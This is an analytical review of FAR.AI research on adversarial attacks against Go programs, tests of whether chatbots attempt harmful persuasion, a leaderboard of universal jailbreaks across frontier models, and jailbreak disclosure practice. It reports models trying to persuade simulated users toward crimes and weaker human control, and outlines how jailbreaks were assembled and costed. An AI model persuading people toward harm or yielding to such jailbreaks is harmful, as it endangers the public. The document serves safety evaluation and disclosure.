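*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The researchers wanted a program that would not make game-losing mistakes a human would avoid, and that an attacker trained with little compute could not reliably beat.

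KataGo's developers had already started on the first defence. From December 2022 they began 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions that contained rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. This soon stopped the original attacker. According to the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat it in 94.1% of games without any search. But further training of the attacker restored much of its success:

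| KataGo network | KataGo's visits | Retrained attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Each network faced a different attacker, so the table does not show KataGo getting worse. The May 2024 network had trained on positions from the attacks that beat its predecessor, but it still lost to an attack that used a bigger ring.

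The December 2023 network was also vulnerable to an unrelated attack, the "gift attack", in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, predicting that it can recapture. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had evaluated as dead survives. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, but fewer against deeper search. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer reported that the network's predictions in these positions do not change when the repetition rule changes. He thought the network had learned from many similar positions in which the rule is irrelevant.

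For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. KataGo learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games. But the ninth attacker, which KataGo had not yet trained against, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using about a quarter as much computing power as the defence. A separate attacker that skipped the earlier rounds won 81% at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defence's computing power, though it too struggled against deeper search.

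The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The original attacker beat this program when the program searched little, and a retrained attacker beat it when it searched more. FAR.AI's paper calls the program "professional-level", the project's *Vision transformer* page calls it "just shy of superhuman" when it searches with 32,768 visits, and the blog post says the researchers trained it "to superhuman levels". The blog post claims a stronger result than the other two descriptions support.

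Finding the same flaw in a transformer, even one that plays at a professional level, is strong evidence against the theory that convolutions cause it. A LessWrong commenter who had proposed that theory withdrew it. The other half of Wu's account, the shortage of training data, held up better. Wu, KataGo's developer, explained that ring positions vary enormously in the size of the ring, the state of the group inside it and the other fights around it. Ordinary practice covers few of them, and what the network learns from other fights carries over poorly. Each new attacker exploits one or two of the remaining gaps. Tseng, McLean and colleagues suspect that self-play causes these gaps, since a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions.

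They also argue that Go should be an easy place to achieve robustness, because the programs are very strong, the legal moves are limited and the game is adversarial. If defences fail there, they should be even harder to build elsewhere. This is the weakest part of FAR.AI's case. The developer's account suggests that Go may be unusually difficult to cover completely, and Wang and colleagues had acknowledged that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. In the March argument, FAR.AI had proposed testing a chess program to find out. The Go work shows that a program can play very well on average and still have a weakness that opponents can exploit easily and repeatedly, and that training against known attacks may not stop new ones.

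The result against the May 2024 network, in the January 2025 version of the follow-up paper, appears to be the latest published test of the weakness. It is unknown whether the KataGo networks of 2025 and 2026 still have it. KataGo is still used as a strong opponent, for example in *CheatBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents cheat. *CheatBench* uses version 1.18.2, with a network of the same design as the one from December 2023. But an agent gets at most eight moves per game, which is probably too few to build and surround a ring, so the results are weak evidence about the flaw.

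### Does size help?

The Go research could not show whether language models become more robust as they grow. FAR.AI had proposed measuring this in the March argument. If robustness improves more slowly than ability, the gap between them will widen. A team led by Nikolaus Howe studied the question in a July 2024 post, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* They trained models from the Pythia family, a set of openly available language models of very different sizes, on simple classification tasks such as recognising spam. They then added text to the inputs to make the models answer wrongly.

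Larger models were not consistently harder to fool without a specific defence, but they benefited more from training on examples of the attacks. These results partly support both sides of the argument over the March post. FAR.AI had predicted that size alone would not solve the problem, and its critics had expected larger models to make better use of corrections. However, the tasks were much simpler than judging another AI's work, so the experiment does not settle the dispute about helper models.

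## Tests of commercial AI models and how the companies answered

Unlike in its Go research, which concerned a single kind of program, FAR.AI compares rival companies' products in its tests of commercial AI models, and the companies can respond.

### Will a model try to persuade?

In August 2025, FAR.AI published a test of whether chatbots will try to talk people into harmful beliefs or crimes. Most earlier tests had measured whether a model changed anyone's mind. Kowal and colleagues measured attempts instead, reasoning that nobody can ethically test terrorist recruitment on real people and that a simulated person is a poor guide to what real people would believe.

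*It's the Thought that Counts* presents the Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE), in which the model under test talks to a second model playing a user. The user starts out rejecting a statement, and the tested model has instructions to persuade the user to accept it. A third model reads the conversation and judges whether the latest message is an attempt at persuasion. The paper defines an attempt as any content with the apparent goal of shaping a person's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it succeeds. The test uses 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial claims, conspiracy theories, statements that undermine human control, and incitement to plainly harmful acts such as kidnapping.

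The researchers tested twelve models from the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Llama and Qwen families. Frontier models almost always refuse when a user asks directly for help with a crime, but many of them agreed to persuade somebody else to commit one. Claude 4 Opus, one of the more cautious models, attempted persuasion on about 30% of the most harmful topics. GPT-4o refused on 10% to 40% of these topics, depending on the kind of harm, and a version whose safeguards the researchers had weakened almost never refused.

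FAR.AI disclosed the results to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. By the autumn, it reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that the then-current Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 all made far fewer attempts, with the rate falling by more than 50 percentage points in some cases. The disclosure may have helped, since FAR.AI wrote that Google quickly began work on the problem. It gave no similar account of OpenAI or Anthropic, which may have been improving their models anyway.

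The improvement at Google did not last, according to Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*. They ran the test on three newer models and compared the results with the earlier ones:

| Model | Attempts on the most harmful topics |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus (2025 test) | About 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025 test) | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | Near 0% |
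| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning | About 25% |

The 35% figure is probably for a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, since a rate that fell by more than 50 percentage points must have started above 50%.

The last two rows matter because Gemini 3 Pro's results depended on the reasoning setting. The post's title says that Gemini "worsened", and its summary says that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Both are true at the low setting, in which the model reasons less before it answers. At the high setting, it made fewer attempts than the figure given for its predecessor. Kowal and colleagues report this further down, but not in the summary. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at both settings, so the companies still differ at high reasoning, but by much less.

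The researchers also removed two sentences that pressed the model to comply, and Gemini 3 Pro still tried 75% of the time. Rates for successive Gemini Pro releases had swung up and down over the year, which makes it harder to credit FAR.AI's disclosure for the 2025 improvement.

Google's testers found Gemini 3 Pro more inclined to manipulate people than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more effective at doing so. Kowal and colleagues objected that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, so the model was most likely more effective. They conceded that Google had too few data points to establish this. The error bars nearly filled the chart, so the doubling is weak evidence.

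Mutalib Begmuratov, who is not part of FAR.AI, repeated a small part of the test for a five-week course project. He ran the conspiracy topics on four open-weight models, which attempted persuasion 85% to 100% of the time. His results support the original finding about conspiracy theories, but not the claims about commercial models and violent crime.

### What the leaderboard measures

The blog has also reported other tests of safeguards, and in most of them the testers found ways past the safeguards. The largest, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026), compared four flagship models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, formerly xAI.

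They looked for universal jailbreaks, meaning reusable ones that succeed on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in at least one domain. The domains were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Half were technical requests that outside experts had reviewed, and half openly stated a harmful aim.

The researchers assembled 1,500 candidate jailbreaks from 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. They chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer chose the other 500. They tested each candidate on eight requests per domain. Candidates that worked on at least half were then tested on 24 new requests, and those that passed that round were tested on all 72.

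| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random | Universal jailbreaks, expert | Average cost per jailbreak | Cost to an attacker who needs one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102–$206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307–$581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | – | Over $14,200 |

The two cost columns come from different calculations, both based on the random search. The average is the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, so FAR.AI must have spent about $3,650 on Grok to find 63. This average cannot be calculated for Claude or GPT because the search found no universal jailbreaks for either.

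The last column estimates what an attacker would pay to find a single jailbreak and then stop. (It leaves out biology for Grok and Gemini, where the random search found none.) In outline:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before one works

The attacker in this model tests each candidate jailbreak on eight requests, discards the failures, and tries the rest on about a hundred requests to check that they are reliable. The calculation also gives near-identical jailbreaks less weight than distinct ones, because variations of one trick expose an AI system less than the same number of different tricks would.

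If no candidate works, the estimated cost is infinite, which is not useful. Timm and colleagues therefore use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three to find a lower bound. If 3 in every 1,000 possible candidates worked, 1,000 random candidates would all fail only about 5% of the time. So if 1,000 random candidates do all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true share is below 3 in 1,000, and that an attacker would need to test more than about 330 candidates on average. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each candidate gives the lower bound on the total cost.

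The $14,200 minimum is less firm than FAR.AI's wording suggests. Timm and colleagues write that an attacker "will have to spend" at least that much, but the rule sets a minimum only for the average cost, and a lucky attacker could succeed on the first try. They also give the same figure wherever the search found nothing, although the formula depends on the model's price and on whether the attacker discards failures early. The figure is therefore best read as a rough minimum across those cases.

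Dividing $14,200 by $58 gives a gap of about 245 times, but the two figures come from different calculations. On the like-for-like estimate, breaking Claude or GPT costs at least 69 to 139 times as much as breaking Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as breaking Gemini. This supports FAR.AI's phrase "over a hundredfold" for Grok in two domains. In the other domains, the phrase holds only if the true cost of breaking the stronger models is well above the estimated minimum. The order of the models is more certain, since it stayed the same when the researchers varied the assumptions behind the estimate.

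Neither the random search nor the expert found a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5, but the automated graders that decided which answers counted may have missed some. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the graders had missed a third of the true successes in biology. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67%, below the 75% bar. The misses cannot be quite that even, because the same test found ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Missed successes are less of a concern for the two strongest models, because the human check of 200 answers from their predecessors found no successful jailbreaks.

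### The Minimal Standard and later rankings

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the ranking. It requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date defences, so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks can reliably produce practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The standard leaves out adaptive attacks, which are more powerful but take more resources to run. FAR.AI recommends several layers of defence, including filters on users' messages and the model's answers, and monitors that read the model's reasoning.

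FAR.AI argues that every developer could meet this standard because competitors already use the necessary defences and have described them in public. A model that fails is open to attacks that other developers have shown how to stop, though one that passes may still be insecure.

The standard does not limit needless refusals, so a model that refused every chemistry question could do very well. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that also scores models on whether they answer harmless requests. A buyer would need both kinds of information.

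FAR.AI promised to update the ranking as companies released new models, but in November 2026 the blog post that launched it, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), still named only the four models from July. In August, the security company F5 (2026) also ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last in its own table, which supports FAR.AI's order at the time. A later version of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, so SpaceXAI may have caught up.

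Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers models released in November. It reports that a single attempt has a 5.7% chance of getting past the chemical-weapons safeguards on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4% chance on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests use different attacks and scoring from FAR.AI's, so nobody can convert their results into FAR.AI's dollar figures. But they are enough reason not to use the July ranking as a guide to current products.

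### From $58 to a nuclear bomb manual

Timm and colleagues report that finding one universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 with FAR.AI's own toolkit costs about $58. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works throughout a single domain, and most of those found by the random search worked in only one. For attackers without the toolkit, the figures show relative difficulty, not what they would pay. The team did not check whether the models' answers were accurate or would have helped anyone.

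*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* wrongly presents $58 as the price of an attack that works in "every domain we tested". The report found no universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5 in biology, and the $58 figure did not refer to success in all domains at once. The post also says the four tests took place "under identical conditions", but FAR.AI tested Gemini two weeks before the others and with a lower limit on answer length, and it first screened Claude and GPT at a lower reasoning setting. These differences probably did not affect the order of the models. In a section headed "An honest caveat", the post does keep the most important warnings, that the test covers only a sample of attacks and that the dollar figures are not market prices.

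Will Knight's WIRED article, *It's Frighteningly Easy to Jailbreak Some Frontier AI Models*, added comments from the companies and outside experts. Knight had watched a demonstration in which some models planned a cyberattack on an imaginary dam. He combined the random and expert results into totals of 448 jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini, and dropped the word "universal", so readers could not tell that each one had passed a demanding reliability test. He also wrote that another AI model had generated the jailbreaks, whereas the costs in the report are for jailbreaks made by randomly combining ready-made parts. He did keep the report's caveat that the models that passed could still be vulnerable to more sophisticated attacks.

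On 1 August the Russian site SecurityLab ran an article by Antipov (2026) headlined *Инструкция по созданию ядерной бомбы за 58 долларов* ("Instructions for building a nuclear bomb for 58 dollars"). FAR.AI had not obtained working bomb instructions at that price. The report's estimate for the radiological and nuclear domain, which also includes reactor accidents and radiation exposure, is $136. Antipov gives the counts and the $58 correctly and explains that a clean result does not prove a model safe, but he leaves out the $14,200 floor. He links to the technical report, so the headline's exaggeration may have come from him or an editor rather than from the post.

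### The companies and the experts

Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini, because jailbreaks differ in severity. FAR.AI largely agrees that its leaderboard is not a comprehensive assessment, and says so in its own caveats. Gleave also stressed in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible.

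It is fair to criticize the counts for not showing how severe each failure was. A jailbreak that extracts a vague outline of a chemical process is less dangerous than one that produces a usable recipe, and FAR.AI's graders checked for specific detail but not for accuracy. But severity does not explain why Gemini complied 249 times and Claude never did. Nearly all of Gemini's failures would have to be trivial, and Gemini had classified every request in the test as harmful when asked.

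A shared scale could help settle such arguments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, proposed one in November, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). It would grade a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's "sustained investment" in safeguards. In their report, Timm and colleagues likewise attribute the strongest defences to more than a year of work at Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to WIRED. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) had described several weeks of work to find and fix weaknesses before the release.

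Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, drew the best-supported conclusion, which is that some companies clearly know how to stop at least these attacks, so their safeguards should be the default and other companies should explain why they don't use them. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, predicted that any major misuse incident in the near or medium term would almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards. That is plausible, but the leaderboard cannot show it, since attackers may have better methods than those FAR.AI tested. Casper is also not fully independent of FAR.AI, as he co-wrote its STACK paper with Gleave. Gleave went further than both and called reliance on voluntary commitments "nonsense".

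The leaderboard is good evidence that in July 2026 two companies had defences against low-effort, publicly known attacks and two did not, but it is poor evidence of how secure the leading models were. Davies (2025) had reported in the UK AI Security Institute's *State of Jailbreaks* that every frontier model could still be broken with enough effort. Within a week of the launch, Gleave himself wrote that somebody had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol that got it to help with cyberattacks. This does not contradict the ranking, which covers only FAR.AI's set of attacks, but it shows that "no universal jailbreaks found" is weak evidence that none exist.

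### How to report a jailbreak

That remark comes from a 3 August essay by Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He and Gleave argue that people who find dangerous jailbreaks often have no safe way to tell the developer.

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but only from accepted participants who sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement requires participants to get the company's consent before discussing a flaw, even one it has already fixed. It is often unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic also has a more open channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, set up after the US government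 forced the model offline.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and directs users to the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may ignore such reports for fear that a written record would help someone sue them, but understaffing would explain the lack of a personal reply equally well.

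They ask developers to make four changes now:

- limit non-disclosure agreements, so that researchers can describe their work in general terms after a fix and can warn governments and other affected companies
- publish the criteria for judging severity, ideally with an independent appeal
- accept reports all year round, across many kinds of harm
- share data on jailbreaks and defences with one another regularly

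In the long run, they want an independent clearing house to grade each report, notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, and allow a limited time for repairs before the researcher can publish. Developers would fund the rewards, and the public would get statistics on how often safeguards fail and how long fixes take. They base the idea on the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled software flaws in roughly this way since 1988. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process.

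The case for a neutral grader is strong, because a company that boasts about its safeguards has a reason to play down a report that they failed. It is less clear why companies would agree to one. The essay relies mainly on persuading them to change their rules and pay for the new body, which is the kind of voluntary action Gleave had dismissed in WIRED. The Frontier Model Forum's severity scale partly provides the published criteria proposed in the essay, but companies can still use it to grade their own failures.
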